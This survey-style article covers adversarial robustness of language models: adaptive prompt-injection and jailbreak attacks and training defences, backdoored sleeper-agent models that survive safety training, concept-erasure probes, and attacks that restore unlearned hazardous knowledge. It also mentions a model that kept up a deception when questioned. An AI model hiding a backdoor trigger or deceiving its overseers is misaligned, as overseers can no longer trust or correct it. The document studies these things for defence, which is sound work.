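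All three training defences used a mix of hand-written rules and optimisation to generate attacks, then trained on them. Nasr and colleagues think adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, against the current model, and even then only against the types of attack the optimiser could generate. However, the evidence they cite comes from image classifiers, where PGD can find attacks during training with little compute.

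### What a narrow training set teaches

Adding attacks from an adaptive attacker to the training set may not make it much more varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the June 2026 paper that introduced the RETA defence, tested this approach on the small model Qwen3-4B. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack Qwen, and added the successful attacks to the fixed ones in the training set. Once the attacker had found an attack that worked, it kept producing variations on it, and the generated attacks clustered around two templates.

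One family of attacks left out of training succeeded in 30.7% of 420 test cases after training, up from 25.7% before. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases. With no attack present, the model completed 49.5% of tasks, down from 61.9% before training.

However, the training did reduce average attack success across five static families, from 33.3% to 19.6%. Before training, the adaptive search had succeeded in 57.5% of cases. Two of the five static families are templates that the generated attacks converged on, so part of the fall in the average probably reflects familiarity. Attack success rose by five points in one family, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed, though that rise is only suggestive on its own. The safest reading is that narrow training gave real but patchy protection.

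Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found clearer gaps between kinds of attack. They studied models that score text: retrievers and rerankers, which pick passages for a search engine, and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. These models are convenient to test because failure is easy to define. For example, an attack works if an irrelevant passage ranks above a relevant one, so nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is.

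One group of attacks edits the existing text, by changing characters or swapping words. Another inserts new material, such as an unrelated sentence. The edit attacks were adaptive, searching against each trained model for up to 512 steps, and the insertions were static. Training against simple edits helped a reranker against a different, gradient-guided edit attack, which needed 106 steps on average instead of 62. It did nothing against inserted sentences:

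| Reranker's training | Inserted sentences that raised the score |
|---|---|
| no attacks | 21.1% |
| simple edits | 23.0% |
| gradient-guided edits | 21.8% |
| insertions | 0.2% |
| all of these, plus changes to the model's internal word vectors | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on insertions also failed to protect it against the gradient-guided attack, which needed 52 steps after the training instead of 62. For reward models, training on insertions did slow down the edit attacks. Models trained on both kinds of attack usually resisted each one nearly as well as models trained on that kind alone, so they avoided the large loss of robustness that Tramèr and Boneh had found on handwritten digits.

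Tamber and colleagues then tested their reward models by using them to train chatbots. A chatbot in training acts as an attacker that nobody designed, because it adapts to its reward model and will exploit any flaw that earns it a high score for a bad answer. Chatbots trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point. In one comparison, another language model rated their answers better 46.3% of the time and worse 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. The gain is small, but it came against an adaptive attacker that played no part in the adversarial training.

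### Does variety help?

If a narrow training set is the problem, the attacks used in training need to be more varied. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas and colleagues, found that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine "skills" from earlier ones, and proposed training on varied combinations of skills instead of on individual attacks. If most new attacks are recombinations, a model trained on enough of these skills should cope with many attacks it has never seen. But the pattern comes from published attacks, which don't adapt to later defences. An attacker facing a model trained on all the common skills would have more reason to invent new ones.

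RETA applies the idea to prompt injection. A language model describes the strategy behind each generated attack, and the system keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far. A judge then scores, from 1 to 5, how fully the dictionary explains the new attack. The attacker's reward for variety is

1 − (score − 1)/4,

so a familiar strategy with a score of 5 earns nothing, and one that the dictionary can't explain earns the full 1. A separate and larger reward depends on whether the attack works.

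RETA compared runs with and without the variety reward. For each phase of a run, it trained a new defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on an attack family left out of training. That family's success rate rose from 20.0% in the first phase to 25.0% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with it. The trends support the idea that variety helps, but the run with the reward started much worse and finished only five percentage points better.

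Their comparison of complete training methods makes a stronger case. The figures are attack success rates on Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Static families left out of training | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| static attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| varied generated attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Training on static attacks alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from adding generated attacks. RETA's attacker was trained against a frozen, undefended copy of the model, so its attacks didn't adapt as the defender improved. Such adaptation therefore can't explain the gain, much of which probably came from the variety of the attacks.

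Full RETA, in the last row, also trains the model to reason before each action about whether that action follows from what the user asked for. An attacker can't change the user's request, so the model can check its actions against that request however an injection is worded. The check sometimes fails, with the model carrying out an instruction after writing that it is untrustworthy. The check can also make the model too suspicious to use information that the task requires.

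With full RETA, six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 2.9% of cases on average, compared with 32.1% for the undefended model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 14.2%. The training and test tasks came from different sets, and the model did nearly as well as before on tasks with no attack.

These are some of the best adaptive results for any trained defence against prompt injection, but each attack ran on only 40 cases per model. The 7.5% for adaptive search is therefore three successes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The attacks may also have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. The same six attacks averaged only 12.5% against MetaSecAlign on Qwen, whereas a single search by Nasr and colleagues had beaten MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases. The two studies used different test cases, and an average over six attacks will always be lower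 than the best of them, so the gap suggests that these attacks were weaker but doesn't show by how much.

### Self-play at OpenAI

Wallace and colleagues saw the same clustering in early runs against a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. So they trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded it for finding each one's weakness. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others.

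In a controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model, self-play against a learning attacker also made the defender more robust on held-out tests than training against a frozen attacker did, and it did so faster. This was true even when the frozen attacker could refine its attacks by querying the defender. The result is direct evidence from language models for the exception that Nasr and colleagues had drawn from work on images.

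OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, which the company released in mid-2026. The tests of GPT-5.6 went beyond the training attacks in several ways:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, new datasets, and coding tasks as a whole new domain | static | resisted more than 50% in each test, and up to 89% |
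| Injections that people wrote for a 2025 competition | static | resisted all |
| New attacks by GPT-Red, with access to GPT-5.6 | adaptive | under 4% of attempts succeeded |

The top row is good evidence of transfer because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, tested on the stronger half, and left agentic coding out of the training attacks. Still, in the worst of these tests a large minority of attacks worked, although grading mistakes account for some of that. The perfect score against human-written attacks is more impressive because those attacks didn't come from GPT-Red, but they were written before GPT-5.6 existed and nobody revised them in response to it.

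Only the last test was adaptive, and its attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks had been used to train GPT-5.6. A low success rate in that test shows that GPT-5.6 learned to withstand GPT-Red. An outside team using different methods might succeed more often, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tried. GPT-Red was also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on ordinary text injections, so the case for transfer is weaker there.

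Even so, the improvement over earlier models is large. On one especially difficult class of attack, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had also received a good deal of safety training, but it was not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker.

### Training on harmful requests alone

A model may not need to see any attacks in training to resist jailbreaks. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and used only 30 prompts, 15 harmful and 15 harmless, to train a small add-on. It turns up or down the output of some attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

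Obidov and colleagues trained the main version of their defense on three kinds of harmful prompts: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and jailbreaks found by a gradient-guided search. Across five open models and nine kinds of attack, the defended models rejected 96.6% of harmful prompts, compared with about 71% for the undefended ones. Training on plain requests alone, without any jailbreaks, gave almost the same rate, 96.4%.

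That result seems to contradict the case for variety, but a difference between jailbreaks and injections may explain it. Every jailbreak in the test disguised a request that was harmful in itself, so a model that responds more strongly to the harm can ignore the disguise. Many injected instructions look harmless. Moving a meeting or deleting a temporary file is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it, and a model can't learn that from a list of harmful requests.

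Studies of activations support the same conclusion. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction in a model's activations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken other classes with quite different wording. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* traces attacks to the suppression of one internal feature linked to refusal, and simulates that suppression during training. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak strategy. If different jailbreaks work through the same internal change, training against that change should protect against all of them. However, researchers found this shared mechanism by studying existing attacks on existing models, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to look for a different one once training blocks it.

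The headline figures for AttentionSwitch come from static attacks. Obidov and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the version trained on plain requests, and an average of 14.8% of harmful prompts got through, compared with under 4% for static attacks. The add-on still gave some protection on every model tested, but the amount varied widely. When another language model kept rewriting the request in response to the target model's replies, AttentionSwitch cut the share of prompts that got through from 52.8% to 7.7% on Vicuna-13B, but only from 28.5% to 21.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

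### Triggers that the red team doesn't find

An older experiment showed that training on the attacks a search finds can also hide a fault without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor that made them pursue a harmful aim only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then applied the standard safety training of the time. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

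Red-teamers who don't know a backdoor's trigger may find other prompts that set off the bad behaviour, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on those. This training can remove the behaviour, or it can tie the behaviour more strictly to the real trigger. The two outcomes look equally good during training and in later tests unless someone tries the real trigger, and whoever planted it is the person most likely to do so.

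Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built these backdoors into models that are now several generations old. Their result shows that adversarial training can leave a hidden trigger working, but it does not measure how often ordinary models contain one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* draws a parallel with a 2025 finding by the evaluation group Apollo Research that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. The parallel is loose because the deception persisted through a conversation, not through training designed to remove it.

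Latent adversarial training might remove a backdoor even when the developer doesn't know its trigger. The developer needs only an example of the unwanted behaviour, because projected gradient descent (PGD) can search the model's activations directly for a state that produces it. Success depends on whether the trigger's effect on the activations is close enough to the changes used in training, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check that in advance.

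## If a concept is erased from a representation, who can still read it?

Like latent adversarial training, concept erasure works on a model's activations, but the attacker is a classifier that tries to read an attribute from them. The older, linear methods stop linear classifiers, but a small neural network usually recovers the attribute almost perfectly. Methods from 2025 and 2026 also hold off most of the neural networks that researchers have tried on them. They cost more in useful information, and their proofs don't cover the erasers that training actually produces. (The term "concept erasure" can also mean removing an object or style from the weights of an image generator, which is closer to unlearning.)

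People erase concepts mainly to make decisions fairer or to find out what information a model uses. For example, a company that screens job applications with a language model may remove gender from the representation before the scoring classifier receives it, so that an applicant's gender has no effect on the score. Researchers may instead erase a concept and test the model on a task. If it does worse, it was probably relying on that concept.

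These purposes require protection against different classes of attacker. If the scoring classifier is linear, protection against linear classifiers may be enough. But the later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a model that behaves the same after linear erasure of gender may still be using gender.

### Probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs many labeled texts through the model, saves each text's activations as a list of numbers, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations for some of the texts. The researcher then tests the probe on the remaining texts.

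Bias in Bios is a standard test set of about 400,000 web biographies labeled with gender and profession. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) predicted gender correctly for 99.3% of these biographies from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.5% of the time.

When a probe fails, another probe might still succeed, so a claim of erasure has to name a class of predictors. A representation *z* guards an attribute *a* against a class *V* if no predictor in *V* beats the best constant guess. For every *η* in *V*,

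E[ *ℓ*(*η*(*z*), *a*) ] ≥ min over constants *c* of E[ *ℓ*(*c*, *a*) ],

where *ℓ* is the loss and E is the average over the data. *V* is the attacker class. If it contains all linear predictors and nothing else, the property is linear guardedness.

### Removing directions

A linear predictor multiplies the representation *x* by weights *θ* and adds up the results, so it responds to only one direction in the space. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a 2020 method by Ravfogel and other co-authors, exploits this by repeating two steps:

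1. Train a linear predictor *θ* for the attribute.
2. Remove its direction from every representation: *x* ← *x* − (*θ*·*x* / *θ*·*θ*) *θ*.

The predictor from the first step no longer works, but a new linear predictor may still predict the concept using another direction, so the loop continues until no linear predictor can.

INLP often removes more than it needs to. Suppose two classes differ by 1 on average in each of two coordinates, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear predictor gives the less noisy first coordinate four times the weight of the second, so INLP removes the direction (4, 1). This changes the difference between the class means from (1, 1) to about (−0.18, 0.71), which another linear predictor can still use to tell the classes apart. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which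 erases all the data. Removing (1, 1) instead would have made the class means equal in one round and kept the other direction intact.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues instead treated linear erasure as a game. One player chooses a projection *P*, which removes a fixed number of directions, and the other chooses a linear predictor *θ*. The first wants a high value of

Σ *ℓ*( *yₙ*, *θ*·*P xₙ* ),

the predictor's total loss on the attribute labels *yₙ*, and the second wants a low one. For linear regression they derived an exact solution, which is to remove the direction in which the representation covaries with the attribute. With two classes, that is the line joining the class means, as in the example. For classification they found no formula, so their method, R-LACE, alternates small improvements by each player.

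R-LACE removed one direction from BERT's activations, which lowered gender prediction accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%. Profession accuracy hardly changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to bring gender prediction down to chance, and by then profession accuracy was 71.9%.

These methods make groups look alike, sometimes in odd ways. Erasing glasses from the raw pixels of face photographs put something like dark glasses on every face. Erasure also doesn't guarantee fairness. In one version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, R-LACE cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6%. But the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession narrowed only from 0.123 to 0.117.

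Nonlinear probes can still read a concept after R-LACE, a linear erasure method, has hidden it from linear ones. When R-LACE was applied to GloVe word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to about 50%, but two nonlinear probes, one of them a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, stayed above 90%. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues therefore advise giving the output of linear erasure only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

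### When every class has the same mean

In their paper on LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that a representation linearly guards a concept exactly when all the classes have the same mean, or "centroid" in the terminology of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025).

One half of the proof takes a few lines. Suppose every class has mean *μ*, and take any linear predictor *η*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and any convex loss, meaning one whose graph never bends downward. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of predictions is at least the loss at the average prediction. So within class *a*,

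E[ *ℓ*(*w*·*x* + *b*, *a*) ] ≥ *ℓ*(*w*·*μ* + *b*, *a*).

The right-hand side is the loss from always predicting *w*·*μ* + *b*. Because *μ* is the same for every class, this prediction is too, so the linear predictor does no better overall than a constant guess.

For the other half, suppose classes 0 and 1 have different means. We can add to the best constant prediction a small linear term that increases in the direction from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1. On average, this raises predictions for class 1 relative to class 0. With the usual losses, such as squared error and log loss, a small enough term always reduces the average loss, so a linear predictor beats the best constant one.

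LEACE uses a formula to make the class means equal while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the means. On new data, the class means will differ slightly, so a linear probe may recover a little information about the concept.

### A concept that equal means don't hide

The condition covers linear predictors with a convex loss, but a nonlinear predictor can still recover the concept exactly. For example, suppose the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally likely and the concept is the product of the two coordinates, which is +1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −1 for the other two. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the points unchanged.

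A linear predictor *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* has an average squared error of

1 + *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *b*²

on these points. Any nonzero weight makes the error larger, so the best linear predictor ignores the input and always answers 0. Yet anyone who multiplies the coordinates recovers the concept every time. Computer scientists know this pattern as XOR, or exclusive or, because the answer depends on whether the two inputs differ.

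Even a linear rule can do better than chance here if the score is accuracy. The rule "answer +1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 1, and −1 otherwise" classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant answer gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. A linear classifier can therefore reach 75% accuracy on a concept where guessing gets 50%, even under perfect linear guardedness.

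### Adversaries that train alongside the model

Another approach makes the attacker part of training, much as adversarial training does. A classifier learns to predict the attribute from the model's activations, while the model learns to do its main task and to produce activations that make the classifier fail. The classifier can be a neural network, so this approach appears to protect against nonlinear attackers.

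In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to hide a demographic attribute from an adversary that tried to predict it. The adversary's accuracy fell to about chance during training, but new classifiers trained on the finished representations could still recover the attribute.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues saw a more extreme version with BERT and the biographies. They trained one model against a linear adversary and another against a neural network, and both adversaries ended up close to chance. New classifiers then predicted gender with 99.2% and 99.6% accuracy, compared with 96.9% on a model trained without an adversary, so the adversarial training had not made gender any harder for new classifiers to predict.

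This probably happens because the model has to fool only one classifier at a time. It can move the gender signal to where the current adversary doesn't detect it, then move it again once the adversary learns to find it. A new classifier trains on a representation that no longer changes, much as the adaptive attackers of Nasr and colleagues design their attacks after the defense is fixed. An evaluation of erasure should therefore train new probes after erasure ends, since the adversary's own score provides almost no evidence that the signal is gone.

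### Protection against one kernel

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the linear game to kernel classifiers, a type of nonlinear classifier that expands each representation into a longer list of features and then applies a linear classifier to the list. With two coordinates, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 produces six features, including the product *x*₁*x*₂, which lets the linear classifier solve the XOR problem. Other kernels produce different features.

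They played the erasure game on the expanded features and then trained a network to turn the edited features back into an ordinary representation. Fresh classifiers tried to read gender from the resulting GloVe vectors. Before erasure every kernel had been over 99% accurate, and chance is about 50%. These are average accuracies after erasure, in percent:

| Kernel used to erase | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe | Linear probe | Small neural network |
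|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 54 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 (other settings) | 55 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 59 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 61 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 65 | 97 |

Erasure protected gender well against a polynomial probe with the same settings as the erasing kernel, but gave no useful protection when the probe's settings differed. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted gender correctly 97% of the time, whichever kernel was used for erasure. Combining several kernels didn't help either. Protection did carry over to linear probes, and also to sigmoid probes, whose accuracy stayed at 49% throughout.

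In their introduction, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues say that a kernel classifier can recover gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. Gender is still clearly recoverable in their transfer results, though accuracy is slightly lower, at 93% to 98% for the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace kernels.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that kernelized erasure transfers badly because it protects only against linear classifiers that use one particular list of features. The guarantee doesn't cover a classifier that combines those features nonlinearly or starts from a different list. The XOR problem therefore remains in the larger feature space.

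### Matching whole distributions

To stop every predictor, an eraser has to give the classes the same distribution, not just the same mean. The representation is then statistically independent of the attribute, and even a predictor with unlimited computing power can only guess. In the XOR example, deleting the second coordinate is enough, because the remaining coordinate is +1 half the time and −1 half the time in both classes.

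*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that looks for a projection that makes the class distributions coincide. It measures the distance between the projected distributions, which is zero only if they coincide, and adjusts the projection to reduce it. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more. The method works better if LEACE equalises the class means first.

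Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a neural network to edit the representations. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up how strongly smooth functions of the representation can correlate with functions of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the representation and the attribute are completely independent. The network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original representation high. A second step picks out features that are informative but uncorrelated with the attribute, and the two steps repeat for several rounds.

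Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. The encoder turns a representation *x* into a code *z*. The decoder receives *z* along with the true attribute *c* and tries to reconstruct *x*. Since the decoder gets the attribute for free, the code has no need to carry it. Training minimises

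reconstruction error + *λ* · HSIC(*z*, *c*),

where a larger *λ* puts more weight on erasure.

The proofs behind these methods don't guarantee that a trained encoder has removed the attribute. HSIC is provably zero only under independence, but training brings a finite-sample estimate close to zero, and a small estimate doesn't rule out some remaining dependence. Simai and colleagues also prove that if the code is exactly independent of the attribute and reconstruction is perfect, no other independent code could retain more information. This theorem assumes independence, so it can't show that training has achieved it. They acknowledge this, and they also state a second assumption, that everything else in the text is independent of the attribute. That assumption fails for biographies, because some professions have far more women than others.

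That leaves probes as the main evidence. These are results for BERT's activations on the biographies, with the Obliviator figures coming from tests by Simai and colleagues:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 56% | 66% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54% | 54% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
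| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

All three bring gender accuracy close to the 54% that guessing achieves, and the autoencoder loses much less information about professions. The LEOPARD rows are not strictly comparable, because Saillenfest and Lemberger used networks from a standard software library as probes, while Simai and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers three times and took the highest gender accuracy. They consider this a stronger attack than the usual single-layer network.

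How well a method appears to erase a concept can depend on the probe used to test it. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that after erasure with KRaM, an older method, gender could be predicted about 3 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues took the highest score from several nonlinear probes on the same kind of activations, and every older method they tested, including KRaM, scored at least about 8 points above chance. Part of the difference may come from how each team implemented the methods, but stronger probes would also be expected to give higher scores.

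Simai and colleagues also tested their method with other types of probe. On a set of tweets with race labels inferred from dialect, a four-layer neural network predicted the labels with 52.9% accuracy, where chance was 50.1%. A nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%. An evaluation that used only the neural network would have missed most of the leak.

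They also ran a statistical test for any dependence between code and attribute. On samples of 1,000 of these tweets, it found none in 20 attempts. On samples of 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of 20, where a perfectly erased code would produce about one such result by chance. This faint dependence may be of little use for guessing anyone's race, but the test detected it only in the larger samples, so a description of the attacker should include how many labelled examples they have.

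### Attackers who know the eraser or see more of the model

An attacker who knows how an eraser transforms representations can try to run it backward. If each output comes from only one input, the attacker can fully recover the original representation, including the concept that was meant to be erased. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with MiMiC, a method that shifts and rescales activations to give one group the same mean and covariance as another. On activations from the model Qwen2.5-7B, newly trained probes detected toxic prompts 86.8% of the time with no intervention and 71.3% of the time after MiMiC. Undoing MiMiC's transformation first raised detection to 84.9%.

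Their autoencoder has no inverse, and probes predicted toxicity with 77.1% accuracy whether or not the attacker knew the erasure method. This is well above the 50% that guessing would achieve, so the erasure is far from complete, though the topic of a prompt alone predicts toxicity 71.4% of the time.

Whether an attacker can still read an erased concept also depends on which activations they can access, because erasing it at one position in a text doesn't remove it from the others. Simai and colleagues intervened at the model's final layer because, at earlier layers, information from unedited positions partly reversed the change.

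### What perfect erasure costs

An eraser that outputs random numbers protects perfectly against every probe, so the real question is how much else can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper bound. Let *X* be the original representation, *A* the attribute and *Z* the erased representation. Write I(*Z*; *X*) for the information, in bits, that *Z* carries about *X*, and H(*X*|*A*) for the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *A* is known. Since the eraser works only from *X*,

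I(*Z*; *X*) = I(*Z*; *A*) + I(*Z*; *X* | *A*).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed H(*X*|*A*), so a perfect eraser can keep at most H(*X*|*A*) bits. In the XOR example, the four equally likely points carry two bits, and knowing the product leaves one bit of uncertainty. Deleting the second coordinate keeps one bit, so no perfect eraser could keep more.

An eraser that keeps *u* bits about the original, where *u* is greater than H(*X*|*A*), must reveal at least *u* − H(*X*|*A*) bits about the attribute. For example, keeping 1.5 bits of the XOR data would reveal at least half a bit about the product.

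An eraser may not be able to reach the bound on real data. The paper gives a construction that reaches it when the groups have the same distribution, up to a relabelling. If each group contains two equally common representations, the eraser can pair each representation in one group with one in the other and give both the same code. But if the split is 50–50 in one group and 90–10 in the other, no such pairing gives the groups the same distribution of codes. The eraser then has to randomize some of the data, which loses information within each group. The construction also needs the true distribution of representations, which has to be estimated for a real language model, so the erasure is again only approximate.

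Erasure also limits how accurate later predictions can be. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses. A classifier working from a perfectly erased representation must label the same share of each group as nurses. If it labels 10% of both, it is wrong about at least 9% of the men, and if it labels 1% of both, it is wrong about at least 9% of the women. Any share in between splits the errors between the groups, so the classifier always mislabels at least 4.5% of people overall. Better erasure methods can't reduce this minimum, because it comes from the difference between the two groups' nursing rates in the data.

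In practice, though, much of the accuracy loss seems avoidable. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from BERT reduced profession accuracy a lot, but the loss was mild when they used profession labels to guide erasure on a newer model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B. They attribute this to newer models keeping gender and profession more separate in their activations. On the same model, Simai and colleagues' autoencoder, which didn't use profession labels, reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 57% and profession accuracy from about 85% to 76%.

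## After unlearning, who can bring the knowledge back?

Developers use unlearning either to remove the influence of particular training data, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their records, or to remove a capability, such as expert knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. For simple models, removing data can come with a proof that covers every attacker who sees the finished model. Nobody has a comparable proof for removing a capability, and attackers who can fine-tune a language model have usually restored the knowledge, often with a handful of examples. Keeping hazardous text out of the training data from the start has held up much better, although an attacker can still supply the missing text in a prompt.

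### Removing the influence of data

The surest way to remove a training example is to delete it and train the model again from scratch. This is exact retraining, and for a large model it costs too much to repeat with every request. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined a standard that cheaper methods can meet. Let *D* be the training data, *x* the example to remove, *A* the training algorithm and *M* the removal method. Training involves randomness, so *A* and *M* can each produce many different models. *M* performs ε-certified removal if, for every set *T* of possible models,

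e^(−ε) ≤ P( *M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) in *T* ) / P( *A*(*D* without *x*) in *T* ) ≤ e^ε.

The fraction divides the probability that removal produces a model in *T* by the probability that training without *x* does. The bounds must hold for every dataset and every example in it. Exact retraining satisfies them with ε = 0.

Suppose ε is 0.1, and an attacker receives a model that is equally likely to come from removing *x* or from training without *x*. Whichever model the attacker receives, one origin is at most e^0.1 = 1.105 times as likely as the other. The attacker's best guess is therefore right with a probability of at most 1.105 / 2.105 = 52.5%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

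This bound covers every attacker who sees the model, however much computing power they have. It holds even if they fine-tune the model, because nothing they do to it can add information about where it came from. The bound doesn't cover someone who kept a copy of the model from before the removal.

Guo and colleagues gave a method for linear models that meets the standard. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate, in a single calculation, the weights that retraining would have found. The estimate is close but usually not exact. Suppose only *x* could have moved a certain weight away from zero. If removal shrinks that weight to 0.001, the model behaves almost exactly like a retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that *x* was in the training data. To hide such errors, the method adds a random term to the loss during the original training.

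The proof only works when the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't the case for deep networks. Even for linear models, the bound on the leftover error grows in proportion to the number of removals. Some later work relaxes the standard. For example, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) lets the guarantee fail for a small share of datasets.

### Deletion without a certificate

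Most unlearning methods for larger models come with no proof, so their protection has to be tested. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested such methods against an attacker who could query only the final, unlearned model. The attacker knew the training and unlearning algorithms and could train similar models for comparison.

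One of the methods they tested uses gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting the data it should forget. On two standard image collections, the attacker identified at least 20% of the removed images while wrongly flagging 1% of images that had never been in the training data. For short sequences of words, the share identified reached 54%. Certified removal with ε = 0.1 would have limited an attacker with the same false-alarm rate to identifying 1.1% of the removed data.

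These figures are for examples that Naderloui and colleagues chose as especially vulnerable. Most published evaluations use random examples, which show less leakage. But unusual records are often the ones a model memorises, and the people they describe may have the most reason to ask for deletion.

Even perfect removal of data does not guarantee that a model loses the related capability. If a developer deletes one virology paper and retrains, the new model may learn the same facts from a textbook. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) raise this problem with treating retraining as the gold standard. They note that retraining removes the effects of particular samples, while a developer may want to remove a whole concept.

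### How RMU removes a capability

Researchers have attacked Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) more often than any other unlearning method. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is closely related to weapons but not itself dangerous.

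RMU fine-tunes the model on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at a chosen layer toward a fixed random direction. On ordinary text, it holds the activations where they were in the original model. Training minimises the average of

‖*h*(*x*ₕ) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*x*ₒ) − *h*₀(*x*ₒ)‖²,

where *h* gives the activations of the model in training, *h*₀ those of the original model, *x*ₕ is a hazardous text, *x*ₒ an ordinary one, *u* the random direction and *c* its length. A larger *α* puts more weight on preserving ordinary abilities. When a prompt touches on the hazardous topic, the later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a useful answer.

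RMU works well by the usual measure. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only one point.

### What different attackers recovered

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, then gave the same RMU model to several kinds of attacker:

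| Attacker's action | Accuracy on the biology questions |
|---|---|
| Asking the questions normally | 29.9% |
| Reading answers from the activations | 31.8% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% |
| Deleting 0.9% of the weights | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples unrelated to the removed knowledge | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the removed material | 62.4% |
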